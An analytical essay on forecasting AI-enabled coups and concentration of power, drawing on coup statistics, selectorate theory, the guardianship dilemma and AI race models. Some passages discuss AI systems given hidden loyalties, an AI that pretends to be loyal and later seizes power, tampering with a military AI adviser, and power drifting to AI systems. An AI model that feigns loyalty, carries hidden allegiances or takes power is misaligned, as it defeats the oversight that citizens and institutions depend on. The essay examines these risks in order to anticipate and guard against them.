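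### How often such events have happened

Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets that together listed 2,141 possible coup events. They ended up with 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. Many of the candidates were duplicates or lacked dates. Others were rebellions, protests, mere plots or events they could find no evidence for.

Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups, in which a leader who already holds office seizes extra powers. This is a serious omission for a forecast about AI, because the dataset would exclude a president who used AI to escape constitutional limits. It would also exclude the head of a private company, because they count only perpetrators from within the state. Their figures therefore clearly cover only military officials among the three groups from which Forethought most expects an AI-enabled coup.

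The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition and covers a longer period. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is about 54 per cent if conspiracies are excluded and 41 per cent if they are included, so a forecaster who says that "about half of coups succeed" is assuming that the plotters have already launched their attempt.

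Coups have also become rarer. Powell and Thyne's figures for 1950 to 2010 average about seven and a half attempts a year. Later updates brought the total to 491 by the end of 2023, which implies fewer than three a year since 2010 if revisions to earlier years were small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still gives the total as "more than 490". The decline has been uneven. The Standard's *Africa coups 10 in five years* lists recent cases including Madagascar in October 2025 and Guinea-Bissau a month later.

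Counts of coups miss one way an army can bring down a ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can also fail to defend a dictator against a popular uprising or a rebellion. If protesters then drive him out, Powell and Thyne do not record a coup.

Forecasters can also easily confuse the share of regime collapses that coups cause with the chance that a coup will bring down a given regime. Suppose coups caused 40 per cent of collapses, and 5 per cent of regimes collapsed each year. The annual risk of collapse through a coup would be 40 per cent of 5 per cent, or 2 per cent. Using 40 per cent as the annual risk would make the estimate twenty times too high.

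The closest regular count of takeovers by elected leaders comes from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that classifies the world's governments every year. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem's 2026 report reclassified Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia from electoral democracies to electoral autocracies, while three other countries moved the opposite way. beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a repost of V-Dem's summary, lists 87 democracies at the end of 2025. If no other countries moved between democracy and autocracy, there were also 87 democracies a year earlier, and about 3.4 per cent of them became autocracies within a year.

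That figure is probably too high as a rate of takeovers by elected leaders. V-Dem classifies countries by how they are governed, whatever caused the change, and it warns that countries near a threshold are hard to place. The figure also covers only one year. But a leader can gain a great deal of power without moving a country across this threshold. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, though it still counts it among the 87 democracies.

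Governments have seized companies much more often than most people in rich countries might guess. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts between 1960 and 1976, about 30 a year, by which developing countries forced foreign owners out of 1,535 firms. The acts were spread over 76 countries, but each of those countries did it at least once, so a rate per country based on them would exaggerate the risk elsewhere. Many of the governments were also taking back oil or minerals from foreigners after independence. An American president who wanted control of a domestic AI company would be in a position more like Truman's, because a court could return the property. Truman's seizure would still have counted under the second question in the table, even though a court returned the mills, because he put his commerce secretary in charge of them.

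### How the reference class changes the answer

Take the question of whether a given country will see a coup attempt next year. The same historical record supports very different answers.

| Reference class | What happened | Attempts per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2023 | 491 attempts in about 12,000 country-years | 4% |
| Military regimes, 1950–2023 | 22% of attempts in 5.6% of country-years | 16% |
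| Regimes run by a dominant party, 1950–2023 | 17% of attempts in 23% of country-years | 3% |
| All countries, 2011–2023 | about 34 attempts | 1.5% |
| European countries, 1950–2010 | 12 attempts | 0.6% |

A country-year is one country observed for one year. The 1.5 per cent rate is based on an assumed total of about 180 countries, and the European rate on about 35. The rates slightly overstate the chance of at least one attempt in a given year, because some countries had more than one attempt in the same year. These details matter far less than the choice of reference class, since the highest rate in the table is more than 25 times the lowest.

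A forecaster might want a reference class that closely resembles her own case, such as rich democracies that contain a frontier developer. That class has no coups, but it also has very few country-years. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no coup in 60 country-years would still be about 55 per cent, so a record of zero is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. A broader class gives her more cases, but it includes countries that resemble hers less, such as those with unpaid soldiers or year-old constitutions.

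One way to weigh these classes is to ask what made the event rare or common in each, and whether that cause is present now. If Europe has had few coups partly because plotters there could not find enough helpers, Forethought's point that AI could replace helpers makes the low European figure a less reliable guide. The figure for military regimes wouldn't necessarily apply either, since a plotter would still need access to the AI systems and some way to stop everyone else from using theirs.

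If two reference classes seem equally suitable, the forecaster can average their rates. Equal weight on the recent worldwide rate and the European rate gives about 1 per cent. She should write down the classes and weights before reading the week's news, because it is easy afterwards to justify the class whose rate she prefers. When cases are very few, as with attacks by states on rivals' weapons programmes, whether she counts one or two borderline events can change the rate a good deal.

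The same reasoning applies to the question about OpenAI's chief executive. The departure rate across all large companies would include many planned retirements at 65. Founders who run their own companies are a closer comparison, but many of them hold enough votes to block their own dismissal, so the forecaster would need to check who can outvote whom at OpenAI before using their departure rate.

### The Brier score

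Once the deadline passes, the forecaster can score her answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If she gave a 15 per cent chance that someone else would serve as chief executive and nobody did, her score is 0.15² = 0.0225. If somebody did, her score is (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

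Because errors are squared, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting their honest estimates. Suppose the true chance is 15 per cent. A forecaster who says 15 per cent can expect a score of 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225, or 0.1275. One who says 5 per cent, perhaps to sound sober, can expect a worse score of 0.85 × 0.0025 + 0.15 × 0.9025, or 0.1375. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the 10-point error. Saying 25 per cent would worsen the expected score by the same amount.

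A low score can mean that the questions were easy. Someone who knew only the 4 per cent rate, and forecast it for every country every year, would average about 0.038 on coups. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported an average of 0.126 for the Metaculus community across all kinds of questions, but the lower score would not make that person a better forecaster. A reader of that post who filtered the site's record to roughly the same closing date got 0.092, so the community's average depends heavily on which questions are included.

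A fairer test compares two sets of forecasts on the same questions. If a coup specialist scored 0.030 and a constant forecast of 4 per cent scored 0.038, the specialist's error would be about a fifth lower.

### How well people have forecast politics

Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the questions had three possible answers: something would increase, decrease or stay the same. As a group, the experts did worse than if they had given each answer the same probability. They also did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many small ones,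 which is a reason to doubt forecasts that rely on a single theory of how AI will change politics.

Results improved when forecasters answered short-term questions and were scored regularly. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament on questions such as whether a leader would leave office or a country would quit the eurozone, usually within about a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best few dozen volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. Those scores use an older scale that runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, they equal about 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used here. Brief training in probability, working in teams and updating often all helped.

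This is good evidence that some people can forecast politics over months. It is much weaker evidence that they can answer longer-range questions, such as who will control superintelligence in 2035. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Statistical systems have concentrated on coups and similar events because there are enough past cases to fit a model. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast irregular changes of leadership, which include successful rebellions and protest movements as well as coups, for the six months from April to September 2014. They combined several models, each based on a different explanation, and gave more weight to those that had predicted well and contributed something the others did not. Their data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and included 45 events. That averages roughly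 1.7 events worldwide every six months, or a chance of about 1 per cent for the average country over the same period.

The team's forecast ranked Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries most at risk. Thailand's army took power on 22 May 2014. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the team's own blog, Predictive Heuristics, pointed out that Thailand had been fourth on their list and tenth on one by the political scientist Jay Ulfelder. Fourth out of 168 is impressive, but anyone who simply counted past coups would also have put Thailand near the top, because it had already had more than a dozen successful or attempted coups, the most recent successful one in 2006. A ranking can help a diplomat choose which countries to watch, but deciding whether to leave one requires a probability, which a ranking doesn't provide.

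Ward and Beger (2017) later described turning this into a regular service, which in 2015 used seven such models to issue new six-month forecasts every month. In Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* (2017), they published the risk of a coup attempt for 161 countries and named Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad as among the likelier places. They cautioned that the exact timing of a coup is generally hard to anticipate. That November the army removed Mugabe in Zimbabwe, which they had not named. A model that had given Zimbabwe a 5 per cent risk would have received a Brier score of 0.9025 on that country, though its estimate might still have been correct.

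More recent work has extended the data, but this difficulty remains. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, from the London School of Economics, presents models tested on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It treats government revenue, military spending and International Monetary Fund programmes as early signals, because officers turn against a government that cannot pay them. These signals would be a poor guide to a coup in which AI replaced most of the soldiers.

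The services have also been short-lived or interrupted, which leaves a shorter record for judging their methods. Ulfelder's annual forecasts covered only 2012 to 2015. CoupCast, which used machine learning and published monthly updates, moved from a research foundation to a university in 2021, and its current team then planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

### Why a few rare events prove little

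Suppose ten independent questions ask about seizures of AI companies, and each event has a true chance of 5 per cent. Amina forecasts 5 per cent every time, while Ben forecasts 1 per cent, understating the risk by a factor of five. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten events happens, in which case Ben gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.0025. People would then probably conclude that Amina had been alarmist, even though her forecasts matched the true risk.

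If one event happens, Amina averages 0.0925 and Ben 0.0981. She wins, but by too little for anyone to be confident that she is better. Even after a hundred questions, Ben would come out ahead about 12 per cent of the time and tie another 14 per cent. Questions about AI are also rarely independent. One alarming jump in capability could lead to a dismissal, a seizure and a new export rule in the same month, so a hundred questions would provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

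No one has a track record of forecasting AI-enabled coups, and a forecaster who correctly said "no" in each of the past five years has given almost no evidence of skill. She can build a record on more common events that involve the same people, such as whether companies meet their deadlines under the 2026 White House accord, whether a named official leaves office, or whether a regulator opens a case. After a few hundred of these questions have resolved, she can check whether events she called 20 per cent likely happened about a fifth of the time. Good results on these questions are some reason to trust her on the rare ones, but she could be well calibrated at 20 per cent and still be very bad at telling a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance.

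## Modelling whose cooperation a leader still needs

To judge how far AI could move coup rates from their past levels, a forecaster has to work out whose cooperation a leader depends on, what the leader must give them in return, and how much of that cooperation AI could replace.

### What supporters cost

In 2003 the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, which treats politics as a problem of rewarding the right people. It divides a country into four groups, each inside the one before. The residents are everyone who lives there. The selectorate is the residents who have a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The fourth group is the leader alone. In a democracy the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and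 the coalition may run to millions. In a military regime the selectorate might be the officer corps and the coalition a dozen generals.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, assume that leaders want first to survive and then to control as much money as possible. A leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which go only to the coalition. The budget constraint is

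R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is the government's income. R is money that does not depend on the population's work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The rest is tax, which N residents pay at rate r on what they each produce, φ(g). This output rises with the amount of public goods g, because healthy and educated people produce more. The right side is spending. Public goods cost p per unit however many people use them, while the total cost of private goods rises with the size of the coalition, because each of its W members receives z.

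Leaders give small coalitions private rewards because they can afford villas for thirty generals but not for five million voters. They have to offer the voters something like clean water instead. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, describes the leader's task as paying the coalition just enough that its members would not gain by defecting to a rival.

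A leader can keep a general's support with much less than a rival offers. Even a rival who promises him a fortune for switching sides cannot credibly commit to keeping him afterwards. If the coalition has 300 members and the selectorate 10,000, the general has a 3 per cent chance of a lasting place under the new leader, whereas the present leader has already chosen him.

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) works out an example with those numbers. The leader provides 352 units of public goods, gives each supporter 43 units of private goods and keeps about 20,800. (The figures balance if the tax rate is 0.55 and people give next year half the weight of this year. The paper prints the tax rate as 0.5 and the weight as 0.55.) For a coalition of 30, the same equations give 229 units of public goods, 347 units of private goods for each supporter and about 28,000 for the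 leader. With a tenth as many supporters, the leader gives each of them about eight times as many private goods, provides about a third fewer public goods and keeps about a third more.

Shrinking the coalition further saves little. The leader spends about 13,000 on private goods with 300 supporters, 10,400 with 30 and 9,700 with one, because a rival would offer a single indispensable supporter everything left after public goods. Only a leader who needed nobody could avoid spending that 9,700. The amounts depend on the formulas, but the pattern suggests that replacing most of an army with AI would save a leader little if one irreplaceable engineer could demand whatever she wants. The leader would then have a strong reason to find a way to replace her too.

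Supporters can foresee this. In the standard version of the theory, they trust the current leader to keep them. Zeilberger also considers the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their place under the current leader as under a rival. The leader then has to match the rival's best offer. In the example, public goods rise to 602 units, each supporter gets 52, and the leader keeps nothing. Officials who hear that AI will take over their ministry become insecure in the same way, and they can still act on it until the system arrives.

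Leaders therefore have a reason to shrink the coalition without warning. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency on 16 July 1979. Six days later, he called the leading figures of the government together and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters. Guards escorted them out, and the regime later executed 22 of them. A leader who planned to replace his general staff with software would probably also give no warning.

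The evidence for the theory is weaker than the reasoning behind it. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) reran the original statistical tests and found that most of the important results disappeared after properly controlling for democracy, which is closely correlated with coalition size. In one test, larger coalitions were associated with higher government spending before the correction and lower spending after it. According to the abstract of a 2008 reply, the theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

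Some later tests support the theory's predictions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road building, which they count as private goods. Districts with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide less the longer they stay in office, but that coalition size matters more. Two of the theory's founders worked on both studies. It seems safe to use the theory to predict the direction of incentives' effects, but not their size.

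### A guard strong enough to take over

Some supporters carry weapons, and a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. This is called the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that plotters who win must then face the ruler's enemy themselves. The soldiers who overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré of Mali in March 2012, for example, still faced the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. According to the paper, people overlook this when they conclude, as is usual, that a dangerous enemy raises the risk of a coup because the ruler has to build a stronger army.

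In the model, a general compares the expected payoffs of loyalty and a coup. Ruling is worth 1 to him and his present position is worth 0.25, but he gets either payoff only if his army defeats an outside threat. Attempting a coup subtracts 0.30 whether or not it works. Suppose his army is strong enough to succeed in a coup 80 per cent of the time and to defeat a small outside threat 80 per cent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30, or 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat four times as large, his army would win only half the time. The value of loyalty falls to 0.125, but the value of a coup falls further, to 0.10, so he stays loyal.

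A ruler who knows that the threat is small can also keep her general loyal by giving him a weaker army. In this example, she would have to weaken it until a coup had only about a 69 per cent chance of success, which would also be the army's chance of defeating the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always balance these two risks, so no coups happen in their model when she has that knowledge. Coups become a danger when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she thinks it is large and gives him a strong army, while he knows it is small, he has both the means and the motive to remove her.

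A government that relies on a frontier developer for protection could face the same problem. Officials who fear that a rival state is about to overtake them may give the developer chips, secrets and authority. The developer probably understands the rival's systems better than the officials do. If it knows that the danger is exaggerated, the officials have given it more power than defence requires and cannot easily find that out. McMahon and Slantchev did not write about AI, but their result depends on a difference in knowledge, which a wide capability gap would tend to increase.

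Paine also explains why guards might stand aside during an uprising. A competent army often survives regime change intact, so its officers may have little to gain by fighting for the old regime. In his model, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime. Zeilberger mentions how quickly Hosni Mubarak's supporters in Egypt recalculated in early 2011, when their prospects under him went from secure to doubtful in less than a month and the military backed his removal after three decades in power. A forecaster should therefore ask what the guards expect to happen to them under the next government, as well as how well the present one treats them.

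### What changes when AI does the work

A robot soldier that obeys orders has no pension to protect, no relatives among the protesters, no need for a share of the oil money and no interest in a job under the next government. A ruler with enough such soldiers would have fewer supporters to pay and less reason to fear that her guards would stand aside. But people would still have to build, update and repair the robots, and the guardianship dilemma would then apply to those people.

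In a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. Each could begin with decisions that have little to do with a coup.

The first is open loyalty to one person. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military systems to obey him. Designers have a reason to leave hard cases unresolved, because few people want a machine to overrule a president on a point of law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the question would first come up in a constitutional crisis.

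A leader who expects resistance to that demand might prefer the second way, a hidden loyalty. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to secretly give a prominent system a hidden loyalty, because the work would take many skilled people. If AI systems take over the research, fewer employees will be able to notice and object. The coalition a chief executive needs inside the company could therefore shrink well before the one a president needs outside it. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its training data.

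The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which can also arise without anyone planning it. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and a company that keeps a dangerous hacking tool from the public is acting responsibly. But the restrictions may not apply to the people at the top. Exclusive access also makes the other two easier, since it provides better technical and political advice than anyone else can get.

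Forethought's case consists of reasoning and invented scenarios, since no one has carried out such a coup, and it assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025. The reasoning about incentives is still persuasive, because people would have ordinary motives for every step. How quickly those steps would happen is much less certain. Office work will probably be easier to automate than policing a riot, so a leader might have to keep his police content for years after he could do without his analysts.

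### Ten commanders

Replacing people with AI could make a leader's orders much more likely to succeed. Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament, and the order fails if any commander it depends on refuses. Each commander complies with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. If the order needs ten commanders, it succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces seven of them, the probability rises to 51 per cent. If it replaces nine, the probability is 80 per cent.

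Real commanders watch each other, because nobody wants to be the only one who joined a failed coup or resisted a successful one. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail. The model can allow for this by assuming an even chance that the commanders generally expect the order to succeed, in which case each complies with probability 0.98. Otherwise they expect it to fail, and each complies with probability 0.62. Each commander's average probability of complying is still 0.8.

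| Commanders the order needs | Each decides independently | All share the same expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 41% |
| 3 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

Replacing seven commanders now raises the chance of success from 41 to 59 per cent, instead of from 11 to 51. The independent version therefore exaggerates both how safe the country was before and how much difference AI makes. If the commanders always acted together, replacing nine of the ten would not change the chance of success.

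AI could also affect what the commanders expect of one another. If they all consult the same system and it tells each of them that the others have already agreed, their judgements all depend on one source. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers tamper with a widely used military AI adviser for this purpose. An army whose officers use several unconnected sources of advice would be harder to mislead this way.

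The example also assumes that the president needs all ten. If any seven were enough, and they decided independently, the order would succeed 88 per cent of the time even without AI. A forecaster should find out how many refusals would stop an order before she tries to estimate the exact probability of each.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Citizens can also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's labour. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI takes over most of that work, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. This can happen without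 anyone planning it, because companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence law and public opinion.

An AI-enabled coup works by reducing W, the number of supporters in the budget constraint. The slow route raises R, the income that does not depend on citizens, while tax on their work shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Forethought about who might end up with power. They worry that much of it could pass to the AI systems, with no small group of people in control.

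Oil states are the usual comparison. A government that can sell oil needs productive taxpayers less, and political scientists have long suspected that this makes it less accountable. Zeilberger's example can show how the effect depends on the coalition. In the last three rows below, all taxes are replaced by a fixed income of 85,000, about what the government with 30 supporters collected before.

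| Main source of income | Supporters needed | Public goods | Private goods per supporter | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on citizens | 5,000 | 717 | 0.6 | 1,800 |
| Taxes on citizens | 300 | 352 | 43 | 20,800 |
| Taxes on citizens | 30 | 229 | 347 | 28,000 |
| Oil or AI profits | 5,000 | 372 | 1.3 | 3,900 |
| Oil or AI profits | 300 | 55 | 95 | 45,500 |
| Oil or AI profits | 30 | 4 | 759 | 61,400 |

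A government with 30 supporters provides almost no public goods once it stops needing healthy, educated taxpayers. One with 5,000 supporters cuts them by about half, partly because its income also falls sharply, but it still spends most of its money on them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report a similar division in their data. Among small-coalition governments facing a threat of revolution, those with plenty of unearned income tended to restrict freedoms such as assembly and the press and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to do the opposite. Clarke and Stone criticise the measure of coalition size used in these tests, so the finding needs some caution.

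The oil comparison has other limits. A country can sell its oil abroad, but AI companies sell many of their services to people and businesses at home, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If wages collapsed, the companies would lose much of this business, unless the government gave people money or the companies sold mostly to one another. AI companies, unlike oil fields, can also threaten to relocate. A government that depended on taxes from two AI companies might have to keep their owners happy, which would put the owners in the winning coalition.

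The comparison with oil states is too reassuring in one respect, because oil pays for soldiers and clerks but cannot do their jobs. Even the richest oil monarchy depends on people who could refuse to work, whereas AI might provide both the money and the labour. Forethought notes that a government with large AI revenues could also face citizens less able to resist a coup, so a government's gradually declining dependence on its citizens might make a sudden seizure of power easier.

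A forecaster could track the slow route with a question such as "Will taxes on wages make up less than 40 per cent of US federal revenue in the 2032 fiscal year?" A low figure would show that the government needed citizens' work less, but it would not prove that they had lost influence, because Congress might have cut payroll taxes.

### Machines that refuse, rebel or have several owners

An AI system might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a colonel would. If one model replaced all ten commanders and refused 95 per cent of such orders, the president's chance of success would be 5 per cent, lower than with ten people deciding independently. Forethought recommends training systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and writing these rules into government contracts, where officials cannot remove them on their own.

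Copies of one model share its weaknesses. A president who approaches ten generals risks exposure with each one, but someone with private access to a model can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63 per cent. Forethought therefore recommends that developers log how people use their systems, review the logs for patterns, and adopt security measures that apply to senior executives. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Refusal in a laboratory test is some evidence of safety, but it matters more who can retrain the system and whether anyone else would notice.

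The AI itself could also be disloyal. Forethought accepts that a leader might stage a coup with an AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. People are less likely to try this with an AI that is obviously unreliable. If Aguirre is right that advanced AI absorbs its owners' power, the leader would not rule for long, but he might still attempt the coup. A leader who distrusted his AI would probably treat it as rulers have treated generals, by limiting what it could do or keeping human troops as a counterweight. Either precaution would keep him partly dependent on people.

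The most hopeful objection is that several parties will have advanced AI. A legislature, a court and three competing companies with systems of similar quality could catch one another's lies and resist one another's threats. Forethought suggests that governments use AI from several independent developers to build military systems. A leader would then need a kind of coalition again. If an order needed two systems, and each would wrongly comply 20 per cent of the time, both would comply only 4 per cent of the time. This again assumes that their failures are independent. Two models with similar training might fail on the same orders, which would bring the figure closer to 20 per cent.

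There may not be several comparable developers. Forethought thinks that rising costs, faster research and government centralisation could all reduce their number. The remaining developers would also have to be willing to act. During a coup, a company with the means to resist may wait to see who is winning, as the commanders did. Shared access seems the strongest protection because no single leader can abolish it quietly, but it only works if the others with access expect one another to resist.

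### Signs worth watching

Judging by the models, the signs to watch are how many people could still stop an order, what those people stand to gain or lose, and whether the government needs the public's work. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people must approve the use of armed or police AI systems | Fewer refusals stand in a leader's way | The old procedure was too slow |
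| Rules tell a system to follow a named office-holder, or are silent about conflicts with the law | The system may obey an illegal order | Lawyers are still arguing about the wording |
| Senior people are exempt from logging, or auditors lose access to training data | Hidden loyalties become harder to find | A company is protecting trade secrets |
| One developer supplies both the army's systems and the tools that test them | A single fault or loyalty could spread widely | No other product is good enough |
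| Rewards for a few insiders rise while others leave or lose their posts | The winning coalition may be shrinking | Skilled staff are scarce |
| Government income shifts from wages to AI profits while press freedom declines | The leader may need citizens less and fear them more | The two changes are unrelated |

It also helps to watch for disagreement about how serious a threat is. If ministers call a foreign AI programme an emergency while the developer's own staff privately think the foreign programme is years behind, the conditions for the kind of coup McMahon and Slantchev describe are closer to being met than the public alarm suggests. Outsiders may learn of such a disagreement only through leaks or testimony.

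Resignations are harder to interpret. Officials who leave in protest show that the leader still needed people who were willing to refuse. If he replaces them with other officials, he still depends on people, and the new officials may refuse too. If he leaves the posts empty and the work continues, a forecaster should raise her estimate of the chance that he no longer needs people to do it.

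## Modelling a race between rivals

A government or company that would prefer to develop AI carefully may hurry because it fears that a rival will finish first. Simple mathematical models of such races differ on whether greater danger slows the rivals down. Greater danger makes restraint more likely in several of the models and makes no difference in one, but it speeds up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one.

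### Teams that cut corners

The models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, several teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

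A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, enmity is 1, and the best team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by setting its own just below 0.2, and it prefers a roughly 20 per cent chance of success to losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team would have to abandon all precautions to win, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and wins the race, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

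For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their position in the race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about their position don't have these reasons.

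There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know all the capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because the best of five is more likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

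Armstrong and colleagues do not vary how bad the disaster is, but the effect of doing so follows from their scale. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing to a rival 0, and a disaster −100. Losing is then halfway between the best and worst results, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. If a disaster were worth −900, enmity would be only 0.1. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, so a worse disaster makes the teams more careful, because each team's own precautions determine how dangerous its victory would be.

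### A danger that both sides share

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft dated May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, and π is the chance that it does what its developers intend. If it doesn't, each side loses D in a catastrophe. The leader also pays I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the benefits. Tan expects S to be close to zero. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following.

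Suppose π is 0.9, S is 0, I is 9 and D is 1,000. A state does better by leading than by following whenever V is above 10, but it can expect an overall benefit only if V is above about 121. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If V is 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 64 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each state would rather deploy first. If D were 10,000, the upper limit would rise to about 1,121 and the lower limit would still be 10. A greater danger would therefore widen the range of cases in which a state deploys a system it expects to do it more harm than good, without delaying deployment.

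Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a state that decides against a first strike avoids the war, so it needs a stronger reason to strike as the war becomes more destructive. A state that holds back from deploying AGI isn't protected in this way if its rival deploys it anyway.

That "if" is the weakest part of the argument. Tan compares leading now with following now but leaves out the possibility that both states wait. He assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, which would make waiting together valuable, but he leaves calculating that value to future work. He cites earlier research by the economist Helen Weeds, which found that rivals facing enough uncertainty may both delay.

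Tan's model predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing what each side stands to gain or lose. Events could test this prediction, which differs from many people's expectation that such a disaster would frighten governments into cooperating. Governments could make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, or they could guarantee the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 48 per cent of the prize before the leader waited as long as would be best for the two states together.

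### When restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the possibility that Tan leaves out. In its model, developed for the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

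For example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 50, a country can expect these payoffs:

| Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | −14 |
| Accelerated | 34 | 10 |

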